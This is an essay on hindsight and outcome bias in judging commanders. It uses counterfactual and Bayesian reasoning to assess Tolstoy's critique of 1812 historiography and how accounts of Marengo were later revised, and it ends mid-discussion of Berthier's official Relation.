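# Hindsight, outcome bias and the credit given to commanders

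## What a victory can and cannot tell us about a commander

A general's plan sometimes wins a battle, but the army's numbers, supplies and junior officers, the weather, and the enemy's mistakes can also contribute to a victory. People usually give the credit to the winning general, reasoning that the general had a plan and the army won, so the plan must have worked. But the losing general usually had a plan too. Historians and philosophers have argued since antiquity about how to divide the credit. The same question comes up for presidents and chief executives, but battles are the classic case, partly because most have a winner and a named person in charge.

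The best-known sceptic about generals is the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy (1828–1910), who was at the siege of Sevastopol as a young man during the Crimean War. In *War and Peace* (1869), set during the Napoleonic Wars, he breaks off the story for whole chapters on history and philosophy. He accuses historians of inferring plans from the result and then crediting commanders with them. His main example is the French invasion of Russia in 1812.

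Napoleon, the French emperor, crossed the river Neman into Russia on 24 June 1812 with roughly 450,000 men (estimates vary). He wanted a decisive battle that would force Tsar Alexander I back into the French blockade of British trade. The Russian armies facing him, perhaps 200,000 strong, retreated past Smolensk. The retreat was unpopular in Russia, and in August Alexander gave the command to Mikhail Kutuzov, who had more prestige than his predecessor, Michael Barclay de Tolly, but largely continued the withdrawal. Kutuzov fought Napoleon on 7 September at Borodino, about 110 kilometres west of Moscow. Both sides lost tens of thousands of men, but the Russian army survived and the French kept advancing. A week later Napoleon entered a nearly deserted Moscow with about 100,000 men, and fire then devastated the city. He waited five weeks for a peace offer, but none came. He left on 19 October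 and tried a new route west, but after a battle at Maloyaroslavets he turned back onto the road his army had already stripped of food. Hunger, cold, typhus and raids by Cossacks and peasants killed most of those who remained. He reached the Berezina river with about 49,000 soldiers and a crowd of stragglers, and the remnants left Russia in December.

So Russia won the campaign. Whether Kutuzov won it is a different question, and answering it takes some vocabulary.

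### Four things that praise of a general runs together

Someone who calls a general great after a victory may be judging any of four things. The *result* is what happened, including who held the field, who retreated and how many died. *Decision quality* is how good a choice was, given what the commander knew or could have known at the time. The *commander effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another available commander. *Ability* is a lasting trait that raises a person's chance of success across many cases. It might include intelligence, nerve or a gift for getting soldiers to follow.

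The difference between a good decision and a good result is easiest to see when a bad gamble wins. Suppose a general marches his army across a river at night without sending anyone to test the depth of the ford. Given everything he could have known, he has about one chance in five of getting across. But a dry week in the hills has lowered the water, and the army crosses and catches the enemy asleep. His decision was still bad, even though it led to victory. Now suppose a more careful general tests the ford, asks the local farmers about the river, and crosses with nine chances in ten of success. A cloudburst upstream drowns his vanguard and he loses, although his decision was good.

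Herodotus made this point long ago in his *Histories* (1920 translation). The Persian adviser Artabanus tells King Xerxes, who is thinking of invading Greece, that a good plan is no less good if chance defeats it, and that a bad planner who gets lucky has won only "a prize of chance".

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who served with the Russian army in 1812, set a rule for military critics in *On War*. A critic who gives praise or blame, he wrote, should gather everything the general knew and all his motives, and leave out what the general could not have known, "and above all, the result". He thought that critics could only approach this standard, because some motives never reach the record and a critic who knows how things ended cannot fully set that knowledge aside.

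Clausewitz thought the march to Moscow could succeed only if losing the city frightened Alexander into making peace, as defeat had frightened him in 1807 and the Austrian emperor in 1805 and 1809. Without a peace, Napoleon would have to retreat, and even an orderly retreat would be a strategic defeat. Clausewitz concluded that Napoleon had judged his opponents correctly in the earlier wars and wrongly in 1812, and he admitted that he was judging from the result. He would not say that 1812 showed the earlier campaigns to be reckless, because nobody can trace the chain of causes all the way to a beaten ruler's decision. He also would not excuse the march, because he did not think Alexander's firmness was unpredictable. His conclusion is shaky because, if each of the four campaigns had a 70% chance of ending in a peace, we should expect about three successes and one failure even if Napoleon's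 judgment was equally good every time.

A general can also win a battle with a sound decision and make no difference to the result. An army of 60,000 might catch 20,000 hungry men with their backs to a river. Its general rightly attacks at dawn and wins, but each of his three deputies would have done the same and won, so the commander effect is zero. The effect can be negative in a victory, as when a general storms a town and 5,000 people die, although his deputy would have waited two days for it to surrender. The reckless general at the river may have had a large positive effect if the only alternative was a cautious man who would have stayed on his own bank while the enemy marched away.

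A commander's ability is also distinct from his effect on the result of a particular battle. Suppose a mediocre general grew up in the valley where the battle takes place and is the only person in his army who knows a goat track round the enemy's flank. He uses it to win a battle that any other available commander would have lost, but in the next valley he will be as mediocre as before. A brilliant general who takes over a fortress with two days' food left, on the other hand, will have to surrender it, as anyone would.

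### What would have happened otherwise

The commander effect is hard to establish because it depends on how the same battle would have gone under another commander, and that battle never took place. A claim about it is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if some condition had been different. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, traces counterfactual reasoning back to Herodotus, who argued that Persia would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not won at Salamis.

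Many philosophers think that ordinary talk about causes already involves counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) starts from the work of David Lewis, who thought of a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. On the simplest version of this view, a plan caused a victory if the victory would not have happened without it.

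The simplest counterfactual account of causation has difficulty with cases where there is a back-up. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, but would have shot if she had not. The dictator would have died either way, but her bullet plainly killed him. Lewis handled the case by following the chain of events. The death depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on her taking aim, and no such chain leads back to the man who held his fire.

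When a general has competent deputies, his plan can win a battle that a deputy's plan would also have won. His orders sent the columns forward, so in one sense he caused the victory, but having him in command instead of the deputy made no difference to the result. Defenders of a famous commander can therefore be right that his orders produced the victory, even if his critics are also right that little depended on his being there.

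Battles also involve chance. Under Lewis's later definition, an event can depend on a cause that did not guarantee it, provided that the event would have been much less likely without the cause. A general who raises his army's chance of winning from 40% to 80% has contributed a great deal, even though the army might have won without him. For a single battle, it is often more sensible to state the commander effect as a difference in chances than to ask only whether the victory depended on the commander.

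The imagined replacement of a commander also needs a date. On Lewis's standard reading, a counterfactual holds the past fixed until about the moment of the change. If someone replaces Napoleon on the morning of a battle, the substitute inherits an army that Napoleon organised, marched and positioned, so the comparison covers only one day's command. If the replacement happens a year earlier, there may be no battle at that place. Napoleon's defenders can fairly ask for the earlier date, since commanders do much of their work before a battle begins.

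A commander's apparent importance also depends on the imagined replacement, because almost any general looks indispensable when compared with an incompetent one. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?*, an article on American presidents, describes a more reasonable test. Its author had examined turning points in the rise of American power a century ago and considered what might have happened with the president's most plausible contender in office. For Kutuzov in August 1812, the comparison would be with Barclay or another general Alexander might realistically have appointed.

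No one can refight a battle to check what caused the victory. Levy notes that quantitative researchers face the same problem, since they can observe one case with a treatment and another without it, but never the same case both ways under identical conditions. Some historians conclude that counterfactuals are worthless. E. H. Carr dismissed them as a parlour game, and critics complain that writers choose whichever turning points suit their own interpretation. Levy supports the usual reply, which is that saying one thing caused another implies that the outcome would probably have been different without it. Historians who refuse to discuss counterfactuals therefore still rely on them, but without examining them.

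Levy wants counterfactuals to follow rules. The imagined change should be small and easy to picture. The predictions should cover a short period, rest on generalisations that researchers have tested, and allow for opponents who adapt, since they may push events back towards their original course. The historian should also compare each counterfactual with rival ones. By these standards, "Suppose Alexander had kept Barclay in command" is a fairly good counterfactual and "Suppose Napoleon had never been born" is a bad one.

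A commander's plan should also be compared with the other plans open to him. Clausewitz held that a critic could not fairly condemn a plan without naming a better one, and he thought that critics who only admire should look for alternatives too. In July 1796 Napoleon was besieging Mantua, in northern Italy, when an Austrian army came to relieve it. He gave up the siege, went out to meet the Austrians and beat their columns one after another. Clausewitz had heard only admiration for this. Yet Napoleon had to abandon his siege guns, and a town that had been close to falling held out for six more months. Clausewitz suggested that Napoleon could have stayed behind fortified lines, where 40,000 excellent infantry would have had little to fear from 50,000 Austrians. He thought critics had overlooked this option because such lines had gone out of fashion. Clausewitz may have been wrong about how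 it would have turned out, but the victories in the field could not show that Napoleon had chosen the better plan, because nobody had compared them with what another plan might have achieved.

### How far one victory should change a belief about ability

Nobody can observe ability directly. People infer it from results, and probability theory has a rule for how far a result should move them. The rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with a 7 in 12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, new evidence multiplies the odds by a single number, the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

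odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 10% of generals are gifted and win 70% of their battles, while the other 90% are ordinary and win 50%. A general wins a battle, and we know nothing else about him. Before the battle, the odds that he was gifted were 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 70% ÷ 50%, or 1.4, so the victory changes the odds to 1.4 to 9. The probability that he is gifted therefore rises from 10% to 1.4 ÷ 10.4, or about 13.5%.

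Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 generals are gifted and 70 of those win, while 450 of the 900 ordinary generals win. Of the 520 victors, 70 are gifted, so a victory raises the chance that a general is gifted only from 10% to about 13%. A defeat is also weak evidence. Of the 480 losers, 30 are gifted, so losing lowers the chance from 10% to about 6%.

The head count also shows how much ability and the commander effect can differ. Suppose a gifted general wins every battle that an ordinary one would have won in his place, and some others. Then ordinary generals would have won about 50 of the 70 gifted victories anyway. Only the remaining 20, about 4% of all 520 victories, depended on the general's ability.

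These figures suit an even fight, but a defender of great commanders can reasonably object that generals do not become famous for winning even fights. Suppose instead that the army was badly outnumbered, and that ordinary generals win only 10% of such battles while gifted ones win 40%. The likelihood ratio is now 4, and one victory raises the chance that the general is gifted from 10% to about 31%. Clausewitz offered a related defence, asking what critic could claim the skill of Frederick the Great or Napoleon. He argued that a critic with less talent than the general may not recognise what the general saw until the result reveals it. On that view, even someone who mainly wants to judge the decision would be wrong to ignore the result.

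Several victories are stronger evidence of a commander's skill than one, though how much stronger depends partly on how many generals were fighting battles. A single victory is stronger evidence the less often an ordinary general would have won the same battle. Historians have to estimate this from what they know of the two armies, the ground and the orders, and much of that knowledge comes from accounts written after the battle.

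## Tolstoy's argument against reading plans into results

Tolstoy learned as a young officer how armies write up their battles. In "Some Words about *War and Peace*", published in 1868 while the novel was still coming out, he recalled an order from his artillery commander after the fall of Sevastopol. The commander sent him more than twenty reports from officers on the bastions and told him to turn them into one. The officers had written, on orders, about things they could not have known.

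The article also describes how soldiers come to agree about a battle. According to LitCharts' *A Few Words Apropos of the Book War and Peace*, a study-guide summary, soldiers questioned straight after a battle give a complicated and vague impression. A few days later a clear and flattering report replaces it, and within months even veterans describe the battle as the report does. Tolstoy said that men who had stood miles apart at Borodino told him the same details, all taken from published histories. *The Battle of Austerlitz in War and Peace*, a graduate-school essay on Tolstoy's sources, quotes a similar observation by General Aleksei Yermolov, who was a junior officer at Austerlitz in 1805. He wrote that the officers he listened to agreed only about events they had not witnessed. A historian who finds many veterans in agreement may therefore have only one independent source.

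In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy used the example of the Shevardino Redoubt, an earthwork that the French captured two days before Borodino. According to the histories, the Russians had chosen and fortified the Borodino position in advance, and the redoubt was an outpost in front of it. Tolstoy thought the redoubt was the left end of the Russian line, and that losing it pushed the army back onto open ground it had not prepared. Kutuzov had called it the left flank in a hasty report after the battle, and officers described it as an outpost only in later reports, written at leisure. Tolstoy also asked why the Russians would sacrifice 6,000 men for an outpost when a Cossack patrol could have watched the enemy, and why the trenches on the actual battlefield were unfinished.

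This is good historical method because it compares an early document with later ones and checks both against the terrain. Tolstoy's explanation for the change, that the commander in chief had to look infallible, is weaker, and he himself qualifies it with "probably".

Tolstoy then accused the historians who wrote about 1812 of several distinct mistakes, and he could be right about some and wrong about others.

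### Hints that happen to fit the event

Russian historians liked to say that their side had planned to lure Napoleon deep into the country. They called the plan "Scythian", after the nomads who retreat before the Persian king in Herodotus. Some credited it to the Prussian general Pfuel, others to an unnamed Frenchman, the staff officer Toll or Tsar Alexander, and they pointed to notes, proposals and letters that hinted at it. French historians cited similar hints that Napoleon had sensed the danger of going too far and that his marshals had advised him to stop at Smolensk.

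Tolstoy answers that historians bring up these hints "only because they fit in with the event". If the war had gone differently, everyone would have forgotten them, just as everyone has forgotten the countless hints and guesses that pointed the other way. People make so many predictions about any great event that somebody can always say afterwards that he expected it.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose the Russian staff wrote 1,000 papers about the coming war, spread evenly over ten possible endings, such as a long retreat, a victory at the frontier or a quick peace. About 100 papers will match whichever ending comes. After a long retreat, a historian who searches the archive for papers about retreating will find about 100, an impressive number. If the Russians had won at the frontier, he would have found just as many about winning there.

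Without the total, finding papers that match the retreat is no evidence that anyone planned it, because the historian was bound to find some either way. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds of a plan don't change. If he read the whole archive and found that 600 of the 1,000 papers recommended a retreat, he would have evidence of a plan, because an even spread would give only 100. A count of 100 might even be evidence against a plan, if a staff that had settled on retreating would have written about little else.

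But a single paper can also be strong evidence if the right person wrote it at the right time. For example, Alexander could have sent Barclay an order before the invasion to draw the French as far as Smolensk and burn the stores as he retreated. If Barclay then did exactly that, the order would be hard to explain without a plan, however many other papers the archive held. Tolstoy has removed one argument for a plan, but he has not shown that there was no plan.

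Tolstoy seems to have seen this, because he goes on to argue from what the Russians did. Their two armies began the war apart and spent weeks trying to unite, which he thought pointless if they meant to retreat anyway. They built an enormous fortified camp at Drissa, where they intended to make a stand. Alexander reproached his commanders for every step back and was displeased when they gave up Smolensk without a general battle. This behaviour is better evidence against a plan than the absence of hints, since commanders who wanted to lure the French in would have had less reason for it. It isn't conclusive, because two retreating armies may still want to join so that the enemy can't destroy them one at a time, and a tsar with a secret plan might complain about the retreat in public. Settling whether Alexander and Barclay planned the retreat would require checking their dated letters and orders.

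Tolstoy's own explanation of the retreat has the same weakness as the ones he attacks, because he too knew the result, writing more than fifty years later. In his account, the Russians retreated because their leaders were quarrelling. Prince Bagration, who commanded the second army, detested Barclay and put off joining him. The Marquis Paulucci, who wanted the chief command for himself, turned Alexander against the camp at Drissa. The tsar's friends and relations stayed around headquarters watching Barclay, which made him still more cautious.

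All this may be true, but most headquarters have quarrels, and a historian who knows that an army retreated can pick out the ones that would make it retreat. If the Russians had instead fought at Smolensk and lost everything, a historian could have blamed the same quarrels, perhaps by saying that the tsar's brother, who was demanding a battle and hinting at treachery, had goaded Barclay into one. In Bagration's case, Tolstoy himself infers a plan from a result, which is what he accuses the historians of doing. Bagration said he was slow because the march was dangerous, but Tolstoy writes that "it looks as if he planned this" to avoid serving under Barclay.

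Tolstoy also concedes more influence to commanders than he seems to notice. He says the Russians could not have avoided a battle if their armies had been united and "someone else, instead of Barclay" had been in command. If so, Barclay's command had a large effect, even if it came from his unpopularity and not his cleverness.

### Orders that nobody carried out

In the novel's second epilogue, Tolstoy turns from hints to commands. He observes that most of what powerful people command never happens, and that sometimes the opposite happens, yet historians treat an event as the effect of the order that came before it. He compares historians who explain events by leaders to a man who watches a herd of cattle and, without looking at the pasture or the herdsman, thinks that the animal in front decides where the herd goes.

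Tolstoy says that Napoleon gave orders for an invasion of England throughout his reign, and spent more time and effort on it than on any other undertaking, yet never attempted it. He did invade Russia, a country he had repeatedly said he wanted as an ally. Tolstoy explains this by saying that the orders for Russia matched the course of events and the orders for England did not. Afterwards people forget the orders that came to nothing and mistake the few that matched the event for its cause. Historians add to the error when they summarise thousands of small events as "the invasion of Russia", and thousands of letters and decrees, to Vienna and Berlin, to the army, the fleet and the supply department, as a single wish to invade.

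Tolstoy gives a simpler example of men hauling a log. Each has an opinion about where it should go, and when it ends up where one of them said, people conclude that he ordered it.

This objection is fair for a single log, but it gets weaker as the number of logs grows. If ten men call out ten directions, one of them will be right whatever happens, but over twenty logs each man should be right only about twice by luck. If the log goes where the foreman says eighteen times, either the others are obeying him or he is remarkably good at guessing. He could find out which by changing his order halfway and seeing whether the log turns. Tolstoy is right that historians should count the orders that failed, but he does not count them either. A count might have shown that people carried out Napoleon's orders far more often than anyone else's.

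A high failure rate also doesn't show that orders do nothing. Someone who applies for fifty jobs and gets one has a failure rate of 98%, but she would not have got the job without applying. Tolstoy's "incontestable proof" that commands do not cause events is that no number of commands will produce an event unless other causes are present. The same is true of most causes. A match can start a fire, even though it will not light wet wood. Tolstoy's argument shows only that an order is never enough by itself, and a sensible admirer of Napoleon could agree.

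The closest Tolstoy comes to a count is at Borodino, where he prints Napoleon's written instructions for the battle and goes through the four orders in them:

- Napoleon ordered 102 guns to bombard the Russian earthworks. They could not reach them from the places he had chosen, so the nearest commander moved them forward.
- He ordered Prince Poniatowski to go through a wood and turn the Russian left flank. Poniatowski met a Russian corps there and could not get round.
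- He ordered General Compans to take the first fortification. Compans's division came out of the wood under grapeshot, and the Russians drove it back.
- He ordered his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to occupy the village of Borodino, cross the river and join an attack on the main redoubt. The Russians stopped Eugène at the river, and the redoubt fell only at the end of the battle, to cavalry.

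Tolstoy concludes that not one of the orders "was, or could be, executed". By his own account this is too strong. Eugène did get through the village, and the guns, once somebody had moved them, did open fire on the earthworks.

Some of Tolstoy's first critics were soldiers, who thought he had misunderstood what such orders are for. Orwin (2012), in *War and Peace from the Military Point of View*, describes the reviews that Russian officers wrote while the novel was still appearing. The fullest was by Mikhail Dragomirov, a specialist in tactics and later a hero of the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78. Dragomirov said that a general's orders before a battle set goals, which a competent general knows he will not fully achieve unless the battle ends quickly. The orders also tell officers how to act on their own once the general can no longer control the fighting. On this view, the officer who moved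 the guns was doing his job, because he broke the letter of the order to serve the purpose Napoleon had written down.

Dragomirov agreed with Tolstoy that troops have to manage for themselves in the later part of a fight, and that morale matters more than thought. But he held that the plan issued beforehand can decide whether an army wins. If he was right, Tolstoy was looking for the commander's influence at the stage of the battle when it was weakest.

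### The march to the Kaluga road

After the Russians gave up Moscow, they marched south-east along the road to Ryazan, then swung west across the Pakhra river to the Kaluga road and camped at Tarutino, south-west of the city. From there they protected the rich southern provinces and threatened Napoleon's line of retreat. Historians called this flank march a stroke of genius and disagreed about who deserved the credit.

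Tolstoy makes three objections. The first is that the move was obvious. An army that nobody is attacking should go where the food is, and "a dull boy of thirteen" could have seen that in 1812 this meant the Kaluga road. The second is that the march did not save Russia by itself. It might have ended in disaster if Moscow had not burned, if Murat's cavalry had not lost sight of the Russians, or if Napoleon had attacked them on the road. The third is that nobody planned the march as a whole. At the council of war at Fili, where the generals discussed giving up Moscow, most of them wanted to retreat eastwards towards Nizhny Novgorod. The army turned south instead after Lanskoy, who was in charge of supplies, told Kutuzov that most of its stores lay further south and that the river Oka would cut the army off from them. It turned further south because the French did not follow and the arsenal at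 Tula needed protecting. The commanders meant to stay at Podolsk, on the Tula road, but went on to Tarutino because food was plentiful in Kaluga province. Nobody said that they had intended this all along until the army was there.

Tolstoy adds some evidence that any commander would have ended up in the same place. He reports that Russian marauders were drifting the same way without orders, and that Alexander wrote to reprove Kutuzov for taking the Ryazan road and told him to occupy a position near Kaluga, which Kutuzov had already reached. The letter is the best evidence in these chapters, because Alexander had picked the position without knowing that the army was there or how the campaign would end. If the tsar in Petersburg and the marauders on the road both favored the direction Kutuzov took, Kutuzov himself probably had little effect on the choice of road.

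Tolstoy's claim that even a dull boy of thirteen would have known to take the army to the Kaluga road is less convincing. He himself says that the natural retreat was towards Nizhny Novgorod and that most of the generals at Fili voted for it, so the Kaluga road cannot have been obvious to a boy. It probably looked obvious to Tolstoy partly because he knew the outcome, a mistake that psychologists have since measured and call hindsight bias.

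Tolstoy's list of what might have gone wrong shows that the march was not enough to save Russia, but it doesn't show that the march was a poor choice.

The third objection rules out credit for a single brilliant idea conceived in advance, but not for a series of good decisions. A commander who hears where the stores are, changes direction, notices that the enemy is not following and changes direction again is making a series of decisions, and he may be making them well. Orwin reports that Dragomirov said Tolstoy's Kutuzov takes in what is useful and rejects what is harmful, which is how Napoleon thought a general should behave in battle. Dragomirov also insisted that feeding an army is a large part of a commander's work, whereas one of Tolstoy's heroes sneers at the idea that a genius is a man who gets the biscuits delivered on time. But if the food drew the army to Kaluga, it did so because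 Lanskoy knew where the food was and Kutuzov listened to him.

Tolstoy does credit Kutuzov with using all his strength to hold the army back from useless attacks. He writes that Kutuzov "alone" understood what had happened to the French and alone kept saying that Borodino had been a victory. If every other available general would have attacked, this restraint was a commander effect too, and perhaps a big one. But Tolstoy's praise also depends on how the campaign ended. If Napoleon had marched out of Moscow with a rested army and won, Kutuzov's talk of victory would look like self-deception, and historians would quote the officers who had begged him to attack.

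### The same general before and after a defeat

Historians said that Napoleon's powers had declined by the time he reached Moscow. Tolstoy replies that they said this only because the results were bad. By his account, Napoleon issued as many orders and plans in Moscow as he had in Italy or Egypt, and he worked just as hard for his army as he did before and afterwards.

Historians explained Borodino in a similar way, by saying that Napoleon had a cold and gave poorer orders than usual. Tolstoy first mocks the idea by saying that if the cold saved Russia, then so did the valet who forgot Napoleon's waterproof boots. This is a weak argument, because small accidents sometimes have large effects, and the valet could have made a difference without deserving any credit for it. Tolstoy's more serious reply is that Napoleon's orders at Borodino were no worse than the ones that had won him earlier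 battles, and perhaps better, and that they look bad only because this was the first battle he did not win. He adds that learned critics find fault with excellent orders after a defeat, and that "serious people fill whole volumes" to praise terrible ones after a victory.

Tolstoy has a fact wrong here, since the Austrians had beaten Napoleon at Aspern-Essling in 1809. More seriously, his argument works only if the orders really were equally good, which he asserts without showing. His other example has the same problem. He calls the allied plan for Austerlitz, written by the Austrian general Weyrother, a model of its kind, though critics attacked it for being too detailed. But a critic could have made that objection the night before the battle, without knowing the result.

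Tolstoy does not keep to his own rule either. He lists what Napoleon could have done in Moscow: stop the looting, get winter clothing made, and collect provisions, which according to the French historians would have lasted six months. Napoleon did none of these things. The criticism is fair, because anyone in the city in September could have made it. But Tolstoy then uses the evidence he forbids the historians to use when he calls Napoleon's stay in Moscow and retreat by the ruined Smolensk road the most stupid course possible, "as the sequel showed".

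So one can say, without looking at the result, that Napoleon made bad decisions in Moscow. The claim that his mind had weakened goes further, and one disaster after many victories is weak evidence for it.

Tolstoy also thought that losers have their own reasons for praising a winner. Whole Prussian corps and fortresses had surrendered to Napoleon almost without a fight, and Tolstoy suggests that Germans called him a genius because it was the least embarrassing explanation. The Russians, he says, had no such shame to hide. That may be why Tolstoy felt free to belittle Napoleon, though as a Russian patriot he also had motives for doing so.

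### What Tolstoy left out

French historians credited Napoleon with events that Russian historians credited to Alexander, and Tolstoy thought that such contradictions made both kinds of explanation meaningless. He singled out the French historian Adolphe Thiers as a Bonapartist. But a disagreement between two partisans shows only that at least one is wrong. Scholars have also found that Tolstoy himself was selective.

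The historian Modest Bogdanovich, one of the reviewers Orwin discusses, agreed that Thiers and Alexander Mikhailovsky-Danilevsky, the official Russian historian of the war, each favoured his own side. He still preferred them to Tolstoy, who in his view invented whatever facts he needed to support his opinions. Bogdanovich did not know that Tolstoy had used his history of 1812. Orwin examined Tolstoy's surviving copy, which has his notes in the margins. Beside a letter from Bagration to one of Tsar Alexander's advisers, Tolstoy wrote that Bagration knew the tsar would read it and so weighed every word. Tolstoy put that sentence directly into the novel. Orwin finds it psychologically convincing, and it may well be true, but she points out that nobody can check it.

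Another reviewer, Colonel Vitmer, found wrong dates, wrong army sizes and many mistakes about Borodino. He argued that in one place the wrong dates changed the meaning of the events, which in their proper order would have shown that leaders mattered. The scenes that Tolstoy's opponents liked also need checking. In one, Kutuzov angrily rejects a gloomy report from the German officer Wolzogen and orders an attack for the next day. Dragomirov thought this scene proved that a general can lift an army's spirits in mid-battle. Vladimir Zemtsov has since traced the scene's probable sources and used a historical document to defend Wolzogen's reputation.

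*The Battle of Austerlitz in War and Peace* compares the novel with the books that Tolstoy's diaries and receipts show he used, including Thiers and Mikhailovsky-Danilevsky, and finds few errors, most of them minor, but many omissions. Tolstoy takes the reader into the allied council of war, where Kutuzov is sleepy and Weyrother can't be stopped, but he leaves out the French plans and preparations. Napoleon takes off a glove, signals to his marshals, and the attack begins. The fog is so thick that nobody on the Russian side can see ten paces. The essay argues that Tolstoy exaggerated the fog on purpose and ignored how the French had coped with it, because showing Napoleon's preparations would have undermined his theory that nobody can understand or direct a battle.

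Tolstoy had good reasons to describe Austerlitz from the Russian side, since he was writing a novel about Russians. But he also used the battle as evidence about what commanders can do, and for that purpose he needed to include the French side. Someone who knew Austerlitz only from *War and Peace* would conclude that the allies lost because they were vain and could not see, and would be unable to judge whether Napoleon had also planned to beat them.

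## Plans written before and after the battle: Marengo, Austerlitz and 1812

To establish whether Napoleon planned his victory at Austerlitz, or whether the Russians planned their retreat in 1812, a historian needs *prior documents*, meaning plans, orders or forecasts that can be shown to date from before the result they describe. A general who writes down his plan afterwards may be honest, but he already knows the result that the plan is supposed to have predicted.

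Napoleon won the Battle of Marengo in northern Italy on 14 June 1800. Historians can compare a letter he wrote five days before the battle with his officers' reports from soon after it and the versions his government printed over the next few years.

### Marengo, hour by hour

Napoleon had taken power in a coup in November 1799 and needed a victory to keep it. In May 1800 he led about 51,000 men over the Alps and came down behind the Austrian army of General Michael von Melas, cutting its supply road to the east. By the second week of June Melas was gathering about 30,000 men at Alessandria, with French forces on several sides of him.

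On 9 June Napoleon wrote to his minister of war that he did not yet see how Melas would get out of this, and that Melas would lose if he attacked at Stradella. Stradella lies between the Apennines and the river Po, on broken ground that would have hampered the strong Austrian cavalry. Furse (1903) writes in *Marengo and Hohenlinden* that Napoleon spent three days fortifying it. The letter predates Marengo and describes a sensible plan, but for a defensive battle that never happened. Napoleon could get no news of Melas, lost patience, and around 12 June advanced towards the open plain in front of Alessandria.

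By then Napoleon was sure that Melas would try to slip away to Genoa, where the British fleet could supply him. Obscure Battles' *Marengo 1800* (2020), a blog post, describes a double agent who carried false reports between the two headquarters, with each general believing the agent was working for him. On 13 June the Austrians gave up the village of Marengo with little resistance. Napoleon saw very few campfires that night because the Austrians were hiding their numbers, and he took this as another sign that they were leaving. He had already sent General Louis Desaix south with about 6,000 men to block the road to Genoa, and another 3,500 men north to watch the Po. That left about 22,000 Frenchmen with 15 guns to face 30,000 Austrians with 100.

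Furse finds excuses for Napoleon. Retreat was Melas's best move, and a general should expect his opponent to find it. It also made no sense for Melas to give up Marengo if he meant to attack through it the next morning. But Furse thinks that a party of cavalry could have checked the road to Genoa, and that the army was too small to spare a whole division. Napoleon's own rule was never to detach troops on the eve of a battle.

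At about eight the next morning, while the French were making breakfast, the Austrians began to attack. Their whole army had to pass through a single bridgehead on the river Bormida, so the assault did not reach full strength until nine. General Claude Victor's men, behind a steep-banked stream called the Fontanone, repelled two attacks on Marengo before General Jean Lannes came up on their right at about eleven. Napoleon was at his headquarters several kilometres away and did not grasp how serious the attack was until around eleven, when he sent riders to recall both detachments. One rider reached Desaix at about one o'clock, but another did not find the northern detachment until six, too late for it to help.

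Desaix should have been much further off by then. But a storm on the 13th had swollen the river Scrivia, and his guns could not ford it until about ten in the morning. He had gone less than a mile beyond the river when the order to turn back arrived.

At about two the Austrians took Marengo for good, and Victor's men, who were running out of ammunition, fell back across the plain in disorder. Napoleon arrived with his last reserves as the retreat began and sent them to the right. General Jean-Charles Monnier's division took the village of Castel Ceriolo and held it for about an hour. The Consular Guard, 800 or 900 grenadiers, stood in the open until Austrian hussars charged them from behind. Melas, who was 71 and slightly wounded, decided he had won, left the field and sent the news to Vienna. By four o'clock the French held only the village of San Giuliano, at the far end of the plain.

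Desaix's division arrived at about five. Auguste de Marmont, who commanded the artillery, gathered the remaining guns and fired grapeshot at close range into the pursuing Austrian column. Desaix attacked it from the front and was shot and killed. An Austrian ammunition wagon exploded just as General François-Étienne Kellermann charged the side of the column with about 400 heavy cavalry. The column broke and at least 2,000 men surrendered, including General Anton von Zach, who was leading the pursuit in Melas's place. The Austrian cavalry behind the column panicked and galloped back through their own infantry. By nightfall the Austrian army was behind the Bormida again, and within a day Melas was negotiating to leave north-western Italy.

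In *Adjusting the Record*, a pair of articles for *History Today*, the military historian Chandler says he thinks Napoleon was lucky to win at Marengo. He credits Desaix, Marmont and Kellermann with the victory, and he blames Napoleon for sending Desaix away, letting Melas fool him and risking an outnumbered army at the climax of the campaign. He grants that Napoleon used his few reserves wisely and that his presence helped the men to hold on.

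Napoleon may deserve somewhat more credit than that. His left was collapsing when he reached the field, and many generals would have sent their reserves there. He sent his to the right, which slowed the Austrian pursuit and gained time for Desaix to arrive. Furse first attributes this decision to Napoleon's "infallible intuition", but later admits that it may have been insight or luck. In some accounts Napoleon also ordered the cavalry charge, at Desaix's request, though Chandler credits Kellermann's initiative. Napoleon certainly planned the march over the Alps, which was the reason losing a single battle was so damaging to the Austrians.

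### How the retreat became a manoeuvre

Napoleon's first account was the army bulletin of 15 June, the day after the battle. In it he still admitted that the battle had seemed lost. But he wrote as if Desaix's division had been waiting in reserve with its guns while the enemy advanced, when in fact it had arrived just in time. He also gave part of Kellermann's credit to Jean-Baptiste Bessières, who had led the Guard cavalry, by writing that Bessières's charge had completed the rout. Joachim Murat, the commander of the French cavalry, had told army headquarters that Kellermann had tipped the balance. Melas, who had no reason to flatter Kellermann, reported the same to Vienna.

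The fullest official version, *Relation de la bataille de Marengo gagnée le 25 prairial an 8*, appeared under the name of Alexandre Berthier, the minister of war. Berthier had been the army's official commander in 1800, but the cover names Napoleon as the victor, "commandant en personne", with Berthier acting on his immediate orders. MuseoTorino lists a Paris edition from year XII of the republican calendar (September 1803 to September 1804) and others from 1805 and 1806. The modern edition, Berthier, Gainot and Ciotti (2010), in *Marengo*, dates the text to 14 June 1805, the fifth anniversary of the battle, and describes it as written for Napoleon's attention.

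According to the bulletin, the French had nearly lost. Berthier wrote in the Relation that the Austrian general had mistaken a manoeuvre for a retreat, and that the French army had only been wheeling. In his account, the French line swung back like a gate hinged at Castel Ceriolo, on the right. The Austrians rushed along the main road into the space it had left, and the French then struck them in the flank. A general who thought of this during the battle would deserve nearly all the credit for winning it.

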